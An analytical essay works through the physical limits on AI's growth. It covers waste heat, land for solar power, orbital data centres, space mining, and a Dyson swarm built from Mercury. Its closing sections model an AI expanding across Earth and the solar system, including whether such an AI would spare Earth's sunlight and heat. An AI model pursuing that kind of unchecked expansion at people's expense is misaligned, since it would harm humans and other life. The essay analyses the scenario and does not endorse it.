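The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that at the growth rates of the time, waste heat would rival sunlight in under 200 years. In 2011 the physicist Tom Murphy assumed that energy use would grow from 12 TW by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold every century. After 275 years, demand would exceed what 20 per cent efficient solar panels covering all land could supply. After about 430 years, the oceans would reach boiling point by the simple formula above. Murphy aimed to show that such growth has to stop, and he admitted that his assumptions were badly flawed.

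Balbi and Lingam find that 1 per cent annual growth in energy use would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about a thousand years, counting from around 1800. They use two danger levels. Based on ecological models, warming of 6 °C might cause biodiversity to collapse. Warming of 42 °C would probably let water vapour reach the upper atmosphere, and the planet would gradually lose its water to space.

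They think their formula underestimates warming, and including feedbacks shows by how much. Without feedbacks, 6 °C of warming takes about 10,000 TW, which demand would reach in 630 years if it grew 1 per cent a year from today's 20 TW. With feedbacks, it takes about 4,000 TW, which demand would reach in 530 years. When demand grows exponentially, even a large error in the ceiling changes the time taken to reach it by a much smaller proportion.

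Nachtrieb and Smith apply the same reasoning to AI and arrive at a much more alarming date. They define a "Kelvin Limit" as the point at which waste heat raises Earth's surface to 100 °C. If demand starts at D and grows continuously at a rate r, it reaches a limit P after

t = k/r, where k = ln(P/D)

They use 20 TW for D, and their formula gives about 440,000 TW for P. The ratio is about 22,000, so k is 10. At 15 per cent growth a year, the oceans would boil in 10 ÷ 0.15 = 67 years.

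One problem is that they start from 255 kelvin, the temperature of a planet with no greenhouse effect. Starting from Earth's real surface temperature of 288 kelvin halves P and brings the date forward to 62 years. More seriously, 15 per cent is the growth rate of data centres, but 20 TW is everything people use. The calculation has every car, furnace and power station growing as fast as AI. Starting from data centres' own 55 GW gives

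ln(440,000 TW ÷ 0.055 TW) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 106 years

*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about Nachtrieb and Smith's work, calls 67 years an upper bound because Earth would become uninhabitable long before the oceans boiled. This criticism of the threshold is fair, but the post treats the 20 TW as the demand of data centres alone. The table compares the time to boiling with the time to reach 1 watt per square metre, using Nachtrieb and Smith's value for P.

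| What grows | Yearly growth | Years to 1 W/m² | Years to boiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All energy use, from 20 TW | 2 per cent | 162 | 500 |
| All energy use, from 20 TW | 15 per cent | 22 | 67 |
| All data centres, from 55 GW | 15 per cent | 61 | 106 |
| AI-focused data centres, from 18 GW | 50 per cent | 25 | 42 |

Correcting the starting point therefore delays boiling by 39 years, but using a more sensible threshold than boiling shortens the time to 61 years. There would also be little warning, because at 15 per cent growth data centres would reach the cautious ceiling of 0.1 watts per square metre after 46 years and the loose one only 15 years later.

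These dates are not forecasts. At 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, 510 TW of data centres would contain nearly 14 billion tonnes, more than twice what geologists estimate is in all the world's deposits, discovered and undiscovered. Builders would have to switch to other materials, or growth would have to stop well short of the heat ceiling. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves say that higher electricity prices and a shortage of training data could slow growth.

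They conclude that building solar collectors in space is the obvious next step. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would profit from that, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Their simulation also leaves out the heat limit. In it, energy use grows until deuterium runs out around 2200, long after the oceans would boil by their own formula.

Curtis and Lugauer model a growing economy in which waste heat damages production and slows technical progress. In their model, long-run output can grow only as fast as the heat released per unit of output falls. In their main case, that ratio falls by 0.4 per cent a year, and output per person is 19 per cent lower in 2200 and 67 per cent lower in 2300 than it would have been without the damage.

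The dates look much too early. In their simulations, the planet warms by 1 to 2 °C by 2100, but at the 1.5 per cent annual growth in their main case, energy use would rise from 20 TW today to only about 60 TW by then and add 0.1 °C. But the general conclusion does not depend on the dates. An economy on Earth can grow indefinitely only if it keeps finding ways to produce more without releasing more heat, or moves the activities that release the heat off the planet.

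### Land for solar power

Solar power on dark ground or at sea could largely avoid the heat ceiling, but it takes up space. The data centres themselves need little space. At 250 watts per square metre, 8 TW of data centres would cover 32,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Belgium. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) points out that they also use land indirectly through their electricity supply, and with solar power this indirect use is much larger.

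The power a solar farm yields per square metre of land depends on how closely its panels stand. Panels packed edge to edge in average sunlight yield 38 watts per square metre at 20 per cent efficiency. Real solar farms yield less because they need gaps to keep the rows from shading each other, and room for roads and equipment. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024), a study of whether astronomers could spot solar farms on other planets, uses 5.4 watts per square metre of land. At that density, supplying the world's energy use in 2022 would take 2.4 per cent of all land, and covering all land would yield 804 TW.

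Forethought's quick estimate of how many robots Earth could support shows how fast the area adds up. It assumes that robots could use 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth, about 10^16 W. At 100 watts each, like a human body, that would run 10^14 robots, or 10,000 for every person in a population of ten billion. Five per cent sounds modest, but the panels would need

10^16 W ÷ 38 W/m² ≈ 2.6 × 10^14 m²

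That is about half of Earth's surface, or nearly twice its land area, even with panels packed edge to edge. Running the same robots on fusion would save the space but add at least 20 watts per square metre of heat, enough to warm the planet by about 15 °C. A hundredth as many robots, still 100 for every person, would use 100 TW. The table gives the area needed for this and other levels of demand.

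| Electricity (TW) | Packed panels (km²) | Solar farms as built (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,600 | 19,000 |
| 8 | 210,000 | 1.5 million |
| 51 | 1.3 million | 9.4 million |
| 100 | 2.6 million | 19 million |
| 510 | 13 million | 94 million |

Roofs are the least harmful place to start installing solar panels, but their total area is small. Siddharth Joshi and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the world's roofs cover about 200,000 square kilometres and could generate 27,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 3 TW. That is about 30 times the 0.1 TW that data centres may use in 2030, but less than half of the 8 TW case, and people would want much of the electricity themselves.

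Deserts offer far more. Solar farms like those already built would have to cover the whole Sahara, about 9 million square kilometres, to supply 51 TW. The Sahara's much stronger than average sunlight would reduce the area needed, as would closer spacing. A sixth of the desert would be ample for 8 TW. The 2024 study placed its hypothetical panels there for the sunlight, but warns that desert ecosystems are extremely fragile and that dust storms have become more frequent. Panels also add more heat per watt over bright sand than over darker ground.

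The sea has the most room. Closely packed solar panels on 1 per cent of it, or 3.6 million square kilometres, would supply about 140 TW and add little or no heat. In the middle of the ocean, where few algae grow, they would displace less life than panels on most land. But they would have to survive storms, salt and anything that grew on them, and cables would have to bring the power ashore unless the data centres floated too. Nobody has built a floating solar farm near that scale in the open ocean.

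Land limits AI sooner if farms and wildlife get their share first. Ice-free land covers 133 million square kilometres. At today's farmland per person, ten billion people would need 58 million of it for farming, and the 44 per cent of land that Allan and colleagues want for wildlife is another 65 million. Solar farms like those already built could supply about 54 TW from the remaining 10 million square kilometres. If people used 20 TW of that, 34 TW would be left for AI. Towns and timber plantations also need some of the remaining land, so AI would begin to take land from farms or wildlife somewhere below 34 TW.

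Eating less meat would make more difference than any likely improvement in solar panels. Even with half the land set aside for nature, this change in diet could leave 31 million square kilometres for other uses, enough for solar farms supplying 167 TW. Food made by microbes would free even more land. Feeding ten billion people that way would take about 5 TW, or a million square kilometres of solar farms, and would replace most of the 58 million square kilometres of farmland otherwise needed. Solar farms leave much of their ground open, and sheep can graze between the rows. However, supplying 510 TW with solar farms as they are now built would cover 63 per cent of all land. AI on that scale would have to use much denser panels, put most of them at sea, or take up nearly all of the loose heat ceiling.

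## Energy and materials beyond Earth

The limits on heat and land apply only to what AI does on Earth. A data centre in orbit takes no farmland and sheds most of its heat to space. A solar panel in orbit that always faces the Sun receives 1,361 watts per square metre, seven times the average on the ground. So AI's share of energy could in principle move off the planet. How soon this could happen depends on how much of the hardware has to come from Earth, and at present all of it does.

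### Orbital data centres in late 2026

On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved SpaceX's plan for a million orbital data centres, as Neenan (2026) reports in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*. The satellites would fly between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists the deadlines: one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. If each satellite ran at 100 kilowatts, about the power of one rack of AI servers, the million would use 0.1 TW, roughly what all the data centres on Earth may use in 2030.

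An FCC licence for orbital data centres is weak evidence that anyone will build them. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, notes that the FCC asked for no bond, carried out no environmental review and declined to judge whether the data centres make commercial sense. It also accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres. The sample layout in SpaceX's reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), puts nearly all the satellites between 686 and 1,002 kilometres.

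Very little AI hardware has flown so far. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a single Nvidia H100 chip, which ran a language model in orbit a month later, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. Google's first test satellite went up on 1 October 2026, as Beals (2026) announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. It carries four of Google's own AI chips, and Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, says the aim is to test how well they withstand launch, radiation and extreme temperatures. Other companies are still at the planning stage. Blue Origin, for example, has applied to fly 51,600 data-centre satellites, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026).

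Google's test follows a 2025 design study, which van Berkel (2026) summarises in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*. The study describes 81 satellites that fly in a cluster 2 kilometres across, about 650 kilometres up, and exchange data by laser. Their orbit keeps them in almost constant sunlight. The study projects that launches could cost $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s, and most of the economic case depends on that price.

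### One gigawatt in orbit

A gigawatt is the size of a very large data centre on the ground. In constant sunlight, with cells that convert 30 per cent of it, the panels need an area of

10^9 W ÷ (1,361 W/m² × 0.30) ≈ 2.4 km²

All of that power ends up as heat, which a satellite, like Earth, can lose only by radiating it. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that AI chips can run at 370 kelvin, or 97 °C. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface at that temperature radiates

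5.67 × 10^-8 × 370⁴ ≈ 1,060 W/m²

so a gigawatt takes 0.94 square kilometres of radiating surface, or half that area of flat panel radiating from both sides. This is the best case. Heat flows only from hot to cold, so the radiator has to be cooler than the chips, and it also absorbs some sunlight and some of Earth's infrared. At 300 kelvin the surface needed grows to 2.2 square kilometres.

Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, sizes a complete 1-megawatt system, allowing for batteries, cell ageing and the spacecraft's own power use. A thousand of these systems would need 5.6 square kilometres of panels and 2.5 square kilometres of radiators. These areas would be unprecedented in orbit, but they are much smaller than the roughly 190 square kilometres that a gigawatt of solar farms covers on the ground.

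The estimates differ on mass. Musk's figure is 100 kilowatts per tonne, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt, while Turyshev's is 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. The table uses van Berkel's assumption that a Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, lifts 200 tonnes. Its last row uses the current price of a dedicated launch on the smaller Falcon 9, about $3,400 per kilogram.

| For 1 GW | Musk's mass figure | Turyshev's range |
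|---|---|---|
| Mass (tonnes) | 10,000 | 34,000–59,000 |
| Starship launches | 50 | 170–295 |
| Launch cost at $200/kg | $2 billion | $7–12 billion |
| Launch cost at $3,400/kg | $34 billion | $116–200 billion |

Van Berkel estimates that a gigawatt data centre on the ground costs $35 to 60 billion to build and uses $0.6 billion of electricity a year, so free sunlight would save only about $3 billion over a satellite's five-year life. To be cheaper, an orbital system must also save on substations, cooling plant and buildings, which make up most of the remaining cost on the ground but last much longer than five years. Turyshev puts that infrastructure at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. For an orbital system weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a budget of that size leaves $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to both build and launch the spacecraft, and nothing for communications or replacements. Canales,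 who once worked for Viasat, one of the companies that objected to SpaceX's plan, reviewed four independent cost models and found that data centres in orbit would cost from 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as those on the ground.

Speed may be a better reason to go to orbit. Turyshev describes the shortage on the ground as one of deliverable power, since a new grid connection can take years and a satellite needs none. But launches are limited too. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared, and Starship has reached orbit only twice. All 145 would lift 29,000 tonnes, enough for 2.9 GW a year at Musk's figure for mass per unit of power and less than 1 GW at Turyshev's. SpaceX's goal of 100 GW a year would take 5,000 launches a year even at Musk's figure. The company told investors in May 2026 that the timetable depends on unproven technology.

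### What engineers object to

Cooling, the most common objection, looks manageable. The radiators are large, but they are smaller than the solar panels and the physics is simple. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips thinly behind the solar cells, so that a single sheet collects light, computes and radiates heat. Radiation damage also seems a less serious problem than it once did. Google tested one of its chips in a proton beam. It estimated that a chip behind a centimetre of aluminium would receive about 750 rad over five years, and judged that dose acceptable.

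Van Berkel's main objection is that the network between satellites would carry too little data. To train a large model, thousands of racks each work on part of the data and then average their results, over and over. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks in a building with 8,000 satellites flying in a cube, each linked by laser to six neighbours, and calculates how much data can cross from one half of the machines to the other. The racks can send 28,800 terabytes a second, while the satellites can send 10 with the lasers that Starlink now uses. Training would cost at least 100 times as much in orbit. Google hopes for lasers 100 times faster, but these would still give the satellites only about a thirtieth of the ground network's capacity. Van Berkel thinks even ten years is optimistic for competitive training in orbit.

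Answering users' questions is much easier to move into orbit, because one satellite could eventually run a whole model on its own. Turyshev expects the first worthwhile uses to be even narrower, such as processing images from other satellites before sending them to Earth.

Satellites in low orbit last about five years, then burn up on re-entry and leave a fine dust of aluminium oxide. Van Berkel cites a US government simulation of 10,000 tonnes of satellites re-entering a year, in which the dust changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by up to 1.5 °C and affected the ozone hole. Launching 100 GW of satellites a year would eventually bring down a million tonnes a year, 100 times as much as in the simulation. SpaceX promises to build up in phases and measure the effects. It also asked to leave some dead satellites in higher orbits or around the Sun, but the FCC has put off a decision on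 that request.

SpaceX responds to concerns about crowding by saying that its satellites would take up 0.005 per cent of the volume between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometres. This is poor reassurance, because collision risk depends on how often fast-moving objects cross each other's paths, and a single bad collision can scatter fragments across many orbits.

None of these objections rules out a few gigawatts in orbit, but launching everything from Earth looks impractical at the scale of the 8 TW machine population. Even at 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the satellites would weigh 80 million tonnes, and replacing them every five years would take 80,000 launches a year, or one every six and a half minutes.

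### Materials from the Moon, asteroids and Mercury

The same 80 million tonnes is the mass of one rocky asteroid about 400 metres across, and the asteroid belt holds 30 billion times as much. Getting material off a small body also takes little energy. The minimum energy needed to free a kilogram from a body's gravity is GM/R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the body's mass and R its radius.

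| Body | Energy to escape (MJ/kg) | Common near the surface | Scarce near the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 63 | Most industrial elements, as ores | Platinum-group metals |
| Mercury | 9.0 | Silicon, magnesium, aluminium | Iron, water, nitrogen |
| Moon | 2.8 | Oxygen, silicon, aluminium, iron | Carbon, nitrogen, copper |
| Ceres (largest asteroid) | 0.13 | Water, carbon, clays | Metallic iron |

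Escaping the gravity of an asteroid a kilometre across takes about a tenth of a joule per kilogram, so a person could throw a stone off it. Moving the stone to a useful orbit then takes far more energy.

Real rockets use several times the theoretical minimum energy. A Starship burns over 1,000 tonnes of methane to put 200 tonnes into low orbit, or about 250 megajoules per kilogram. A satellite that weighs 10 kilograms per kilowatt generates that much energy per kilogram in a month, so energy is a minor obstacle to launching from Earth. It is a smaller one on the Moon, which has no air, so an electromagnetic track could throw cargo into space using little more than the minimum energy. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 50 megajoules, 18 times the energy needed to lift it off the Moon.

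The right chemical elements are harder to obtain. On Earth, hot water moving through rock has concentrated copper, tin and many other metals into ores. The Moon never had much water, so its copper is spread through the rock at a few parts per million, and builders there would use aluminium wiring instead. Plastics, lubricants and most chip-making chemicals need carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, chlorine or fluorine, and lunar soil contains little of these apart from some ice in dark craters near the poles. Carbon-rich asteroids have carbon, water and nitrogen, and metallic ones have iron and nickel. No single body seems to offer everything in convenient form, so an industry in space would have to trade among several or import the scarce elements from Earth.

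People have very little experience extracting and using materials in space. Sample-return missions have brought back a total of about 127 grams from asteroids, and nobody has yet made a structural part or a solar cell in space from material found there.

### Taking Mercury apart

In "Eternity in six hours" (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how hard it would be for a civilisation to reach other galaxies. The title refers to their estimate that six hours of the Sun's output could launch probes to every galaxy within range. To collect that energy, they proposed building a Dyson swarm out of Mercury, which is close to the Sun, rich in metal, and has weak gravity and almost no atmosphere.

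The plan to build solar collectors from Mercury assumes that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material off the planet, that half the material is usable, and that making it into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years. Half of Mercury's mass is enough to cover a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun with collectors weighing up to 3.9 kilograms per square metre.

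The feedback loop follows from these numbers. Sunlight at Mercury averages about 9,100 watts per square metre. In five years, one square metre of collector provides

lifting power: 9,100 W × 1/3 × 1/10 ≈ 300 W

mass lifted: 300 W × 1.58 × 10^8 s ÷ 9.0 × 10^6 J/kg ≈ 5,300 kg

new collectors: 5,300 kg × 1/2 ÷ 3.9 kg/m² ≈ 680 m²

and each of the 680 new square metres does the same in the next five years. Starting from one square kilometre, six rounds give 10^17 square kilometres. Surrounding the Sun at that distance takes only 4 × 10^16. This simplified version of the loop takes just under 30 years, and Armstrong and Sandberg's own figure is 31. Most of the planet goes in the last four.

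The result depends little on efficiency. If each square metre supplied the energy for only 68 more instead of 680, the job would take about 45 years. The energy budget is also reasonable. Lifting uses a tenth of the power, which leaves 81 megajoules to mine and refine each kilogram, more than aluminium smelting needs.

The weak point in Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate is the implicit assumption that the machinery can grow as fast as the power supply. Growth of 680-fold in five years means doubling about every six months, and the diggers, smelters, factories and launchers have to keep that pace as well as the collectors. This requires full automation, with no part that takes longer than that to copy. Growing from one square kilometre of collectors to a full swarm takes 55 doublings. That would take 55 years at one doubling a year, the pace that Forethought's estimates of robot growth suggest,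 or about 275 years at one doubling every five years.

Heat would also slow the final stage. Launchers that wasted a tenth of their energy would release nearly 1 megajoule of heat for each kilogram they sent up. If most of Mercury were launched in four years, its surface would have to reach about 4,000 °C to radiate that heat away. The cargo would have to carry the heat off instead, and would leave red hot. Most of Mercury's iron is in the core, under hundreds of kilometres of rock. But a swarm could need much less material than Armstrong and Sandberg allowed for. At 100 grams per square metre, a complete swarm would weigh 4 × 10^21 kilograms, a little over half the mass of Mercury's crust.

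The argument needed only a rough estimate, because it was meant to show that a civilisation could do this quickly by astronomical standards. An estimate of 300 years would have supported it as well as 31. For people living on Earth while it happens, the difference between 31 and 300 years is considerable.

### A more modest swarm

In *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021), an undergraduate study from Edinburgh, Jack Smith starts from existing spacecraft and prefers Mars to Mercury for building the swarm. Entering orbit around Mercury takes a change of speed of 12.6 kilometres per second, compared with 2.8 for Mars, and Mercury has no air to slow a lander. Machines on its surface would also face temperature swings between about 450 °C and −170 °C. Iron makes up 14 per cent of the Martian crust but 1 per cent of Mercury's.

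In Smith's proposal, factories on the Martian surface would build 5.5 billion satellites, and electromagnetic launchers would put them in orbit around the planet. Smith estimates that construction could start by 2040 and that within fifty years the swarm could supply 18 TW, about what people use now. That is one part in 20 trillion of the power that Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would capture after 31 years. Even the smaller swarm would require finishing three or four satellites every second for fifty years.

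Smith places Mars 1.88 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, but 1.88 is the length of the Martian year in Earth years. The correct ratio is 1.52. Sunlight at Mars is therefore about 590 watts per square metre, not 387 as Smith has it, and the swarm could be a third smaller. Mercury would still get 15 times as much light as Mars. Mars suits builders who have to bring people and machines from Earth, but it would make less sense for an industry already growing in space.

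### The years before space is plentiful

Until machines in space can make nearly everything they need, their growth depends on Earth's mines, chip plants and launch sites. During those years, AI's demand for energy and materials may rise fast while the abundant supplies in space are still out of reach, and AI would be sharing Earth's supplies with people and other species.

Nobody knows how long this period would last. It might be short, because the first factory could be small. A NASA summer study in 1980 designed a 100-tonne lunar factory that could copy itself in a year, making 90 to 96 per cent of its own mass on site and importing the rest. In 2013 Philip Metzger and colleagues at NASA calculated that as little as 12 tonnes of machines, landed on the Moon over about 20 years, could start an industry that eventually needed nothing from Earth. After a few more decades it could outproduce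 the United States millions of times over. If a 100-tonne factory doubled every year, it would reach 80 million tonnes, the mass of the satellites needed for 8 TW, within 20 years. Advanced AI would presumably help most by providing the labour and on-site design that such plans lacked.

The first argument for a long period is that some parts, especially electronics, are very hard to make. In Metzger's plan, space industry starts with crude local products and imports electronics until later generations of machines can make them. Chips are light enough to launch without much difficulty, but making them takes some of the most complicated factories that exist, with suppliers in many countries. At 2 kilowatts per chip, an 8 TW machine population would need four billion chips like the H100, more than 250 times as many as the world had in early 2026. If space industry keeps importing even a fixed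 4 per cent of its mass, Earth's factories must double their output of those imports each time space industry doubles. Distance also adds delays, because good launch windows to Mars come only about every two years.

Cost will also keep most new data centres on Earth. Companies will move to orbit only when land, grid connections or the law make Earth the more expensive place to build.

Suppose data centres on Earth and a 100-tonne factory on the Moon both start now and double at the same rate. After 13 doublings, the data centres have grown from 55 GW to the loose heat ceiling of about 500 TW, while the lunar industry weighs nearly a million tonnes. If all of that mass became satellites at 10 kilograms per kilowatt, they would supply 0.09 TW. The space industry can catch up before Earth reaches the ceiling only if it doubles much faster, it starts much bigger, or something holds back growth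 on Earth. If it started with a million tonnes of factories launched from Earth, it could supply about 900 TW after the same 13 doublings. Launching them would take 5,000 Starship flights, as many as SpaceX hopes to make in a single year.

Earth could supply the materials for such a start, since a million tonnes is 1 to 2 per cent of the aluminium the world smelts each year. The heavier burden on people and other life would come from whatever AI built on Earth in the meantime, and an AI trying to expand quickly would have reason to build a great deal there first. According to published estimates, the dependence on Earth could end within about 20 years of a serious start, but these estimates assume machines that nobody has built. If each doubling took five years, or if making chips away from Earth remained difficult, the dependence could easily last a century.

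## Keeping Earth habitable beside a large solar collector

If an AI built a Dyson swarm near Mercury's orbit, sparing Earth's sunlight would require a hole in the swarm that follows Earth around the Sun. The hole would have to be thousands of times larger than is commonly argued. The common argument relies on the fact that Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, but this fraction measures only the light that lands on Earth. The hole would also not protect Earth from the swarm's heat, which is probably the harder problem.

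### How big the hole has to be

Earth gets light from the Sun's whole disc, which is 109 times as wide as Earth. That light fills a column that narrows from the Sun's width to Earth's, and any collector inside the column blocks some of it. The hole must therefore take up a larger share of the swarm than Earth takes of the sunlight. The two shares would be equal if the Sun were a point.

The column narrows steadily from the Sun's radius of 696,000 km to Earth's of 6,400 km. Mercury's average distance from the Sun is 57.9 million km, or 0.387 of Earth's, so a swarm there needs a hole with a radius of

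696,000 km − 0.387 × (696,000 − 6,400) km ≈ 429,000 km

A hole of radius r in a sphere of radius x takes up πr² ÷ 4πx² of its area, which simplifies to (r ÷ 2x)²:

(429,000 ÷ 115,800,000)² ≈ 1.4 × 10^-5

That is one part in 73,000, or 30,000 times the usual figure. The whole difference arises because most of the light that passes through the hole misses Earth. Sunlight passing through any one point in the hole spreads into a disc about 1.1 million km in radius at Earth's distance, and Earth fills one part in 30,000 of that disc.

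| Swarm's distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Radius of hole (km) | Share of the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 627,000 | 4.4 × 10^-4 |
| 0.387 (Mercury) | 429,000 | 1.4 × 10^-5 |
| 0.72 (Venus) | 197,000 | 8 × 10^-7 |
| 0.99 | 13,000 | 2 × 10^-9 |

Collectors beyond Earth's orbit don't need a hole. Extra collectors there could catch most of the light that passes through the hole and misses Earth, but even without them, the loss is only 0.0014 per cent of the Sun's output. The hole doesn't have to be perfectly clear, because the biosphere could spare about 1 per cent of its sunlight.

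### Making the hole follow Earth

A collector at Mercury's distance orbits the Sun in 88 days, while Earth takes a year, so a gap left between collectors would move out of line with Earth within hours. According to a note in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, gaps that follow Earth are physically possible but hard to set up, because collectors closer to the Sun have to orbit faster.

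A proposal on an online forum would leave a narrow belt of the sphere permanently empty, all the way around in the plane of Earth's orbit, so that the column always passed through it. The belt would need to be 0.85 degrees wide and would take up 0.74 per cent of the sphere, nearly 200 times the proposal's own estimate, which used Earth's width instead of the column's. The main problem is that orbiting collectors cannot stay out of the belt. Every orbit lies in a plane that passes through the Sun, so a collector on a tilted orbit crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice each time around, and a collector on an untilted orbit is always in that plane.

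A solid shell around the Sun that turned once a year to keep a window facing Earth would fail for two reasons, according to Wright (2020), a review of the physics of Dyson spheres. The Sun's gravity exerts no net pull on a uniform shell around it, so nothing would keep the shell centred, and it could drift into the Sun. The shell would also buckle under its own weight unless its material were about a billion times stiffer than any known.

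Careful timing might keep the column clear. A collector whose orbit takes exactly a quarter of a year crosses the plane of Earth's orbit eight times a year, and Earth is at the same point for each crossing as it was the year before. If the collector starts at the right moment, none of these crossings falls inside the column. Only about 2 per cent of the possible starting times are unsuitable for steeply tilted orbits, but the share is larger for shallow ones.

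The timing method makes collisions harder to avoid, however. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki 2025) shows that circular orbits of the same size must cross unless they lie in the same plane. All quarter-year orbits are the same size, so billions of collectors would have to avoid hitting one another as well as blocking Earth's sunlight. Spreading them over different distances would reduce the crossings, but their orbits would then no longer be synchronized with Earth's year.

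It looks simpler to let collectors pass through the column and turn edge-on to the Sun while they are in it, because a thin sheet casts almost no shadow when edge-on. A collector orbiting in Earth's plane at Mercury's distance would enter the column every 116 days and take up to 6.6 hours to cross it. Most tilted collectors would enter less often. At any moment about 14 in every million would be edge-on, so the owner would lose no more power than with a permanent hole. However, every collector would have to turn at the right time for as long as the swarm exists.

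### Hovering collectors, mirrors and lamps

A light enough collector would not need to orbit, because the pressure of sunlight could hold it up against the Sun's gravity. Wright puts the limit at about 0.8 grams per square metre, comparable to the thinnest gold leaf. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) gives 1.53 grams for a perfect mirror, because reflected light pushes twice as hard as absorbed light. An aluminium film only 15 nanometres thick still reflects well and weighs 0.04 grams per square metre, which leaves most of the mass limit for structure.

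The empty belt would work with hovering collectors because they could stay above or below it. The owner could even fill most of the belt with slightly heavier collectors, leaving only a hole for Earth's sunlight. If light pressure cancelled 94 per cent of the Sun's gravity, a collector at Mercury's distance would orbit the Sun once a year, as Earth does, so the hole would stay in line with Earth.

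Hovering collectors have their own stability problem. Far from the Sun, gravity and light pressure weaken with distance at the same rate, so nothing returns a drifting collector to its place. McInnes shows that near the Sun the balance is unstable. A dense cloud of reflectors could be stable without active control, because the inner reflectors shade the outer ones, so one that drifts outward gets less light and falls back. But a cloud that dense would also block Earth's sunlight, so collectors that let that light through would probably need active steering.

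The owner could also close the hole in the collector and light Earth some other way, such as with mirrors. *Dust to Dust* (Lacki 2026) explains that no mirror can look brighter than the Sun. To replace the Sun, mirrors would therefore have to fill as much of the sky as it does. At 1.5 million km from Earth, that takes a mirror 7,000 km in radius, slightly larger than Earth. The mirror also needs sunlight, so the collector would still need a hole somewhere else. A convenient place for it would be over the Sun's pole, where few orbits pass, but a mirror there would need a radius of about a million km because it would be much farther from Earth.

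Lamps can be as bright as their makers like. With collectors that are 30 per cent efficient and lamps that are 70 per cent efficient, replacing all of Earth's sunlight would take

1.74 × 10^17 W ÷ (0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 8 × 10^17 W

or one part in 460 million of the Sun's output. That is thousands of times less than the light that passes through an open hole at Mercury's distance. At 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the lamps would weigh 1.7 × 10^15 kilograms, more than everything people have built. They are the worst option for safety, however, because everyone on Earth would depend on somebody keeping them switched on.

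A hole in the collector can't keep Earth lit if the Sun gives out less light. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* also mentions proposals to lift matter out of the Sun and fuse it in power plants. Lifting a kilogram off the Sun's surface takes at least 1.9 × 10^11 joules. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases 6.3 × 10^14 joules, enough in principle to lift another 3,300 kilograms. The output of a star like the Sun is roughly proportional to the fourth power of its mass, so removing a quarter of 1 per cent of the Sun would eventually dim it by about 1 per cent, the most that the biosphere could readily spare. Lifting that much would take the Sun's whole output for about 80,000 years, or less time if fusion plants supplied extra energy. Removing matter very slowly might even help Earth by offsetting the Sun's natural brightening of about 1 per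 cent every 100 million years.

### Heat from the swarm

Wright (2023) points out in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that a swarm of solar collectors has to radiate away all the energy it receives, including whatever it uses for computing. Except for any power the owner beams elsewhere, this energy leaves as infrared. If the swarm is complete and the infrared spreads evenly in all directions, Earth receives the same 1,361 watts per square metre that it now gets from sunlight.

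Suppose the swarm is at Mercury's distance and has a hole for Earth. Earth then gets its normal sunlight and the infrared as well. Averaged over its surface, it absorbs 238 watts per square metre of sunlight, and it would absorb nearly all of the infrared, another 340. The simple formula for Earth's temperature gives

T = 288 K × (578 ÷ 238)^(1/4) ≈ 360 K

or about 72 °C of warming before feedbacks. The air would absorb much of the infrared before it reached the ground, so the figure is rough, but it is far above the 42 °C at which Balbi and Lingam expect a planet to start losing its water.

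The table compares swarms inside Earth's orbit that do not aim their heat. It uses 0.76 °C of warming per watt per square metre for the small swarms. That figure does not hold for very large changes, so the table uses the simple formula for the complete swarms, which probably underestimates the warming.

| Swarm | Sunlight absorbed (W/m²) | Infrared absorbed (W/m²) | Warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
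| 1 per cent, no hole | 235.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 per cent, with hole | 238 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Complete, no hole | 0 | 340 | 27 |
| Complete, with hole | 238 | 340 | 72 |

In each case, a hole in the swarm makes Earth hotter. Without one, a complete swarm would leave Earth dark and kill nearly all plants, but the planet would not freeze. At 1 per cent coverage, Earth could do without a hole, since the swarm's infrared slightly more than makes up for the lost sunlight. The excess would use up the whole of the loose heat ceiling, leaving none for machines on Earth. A swarm of this size would still catch about 190 billion times the power people use today.

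A swarm that stayed at 1 per cent coverage would avoid most of these problems, but a growing one would reach complete coverage in fewer than seven doublings, or under seven years if it doubled every year.

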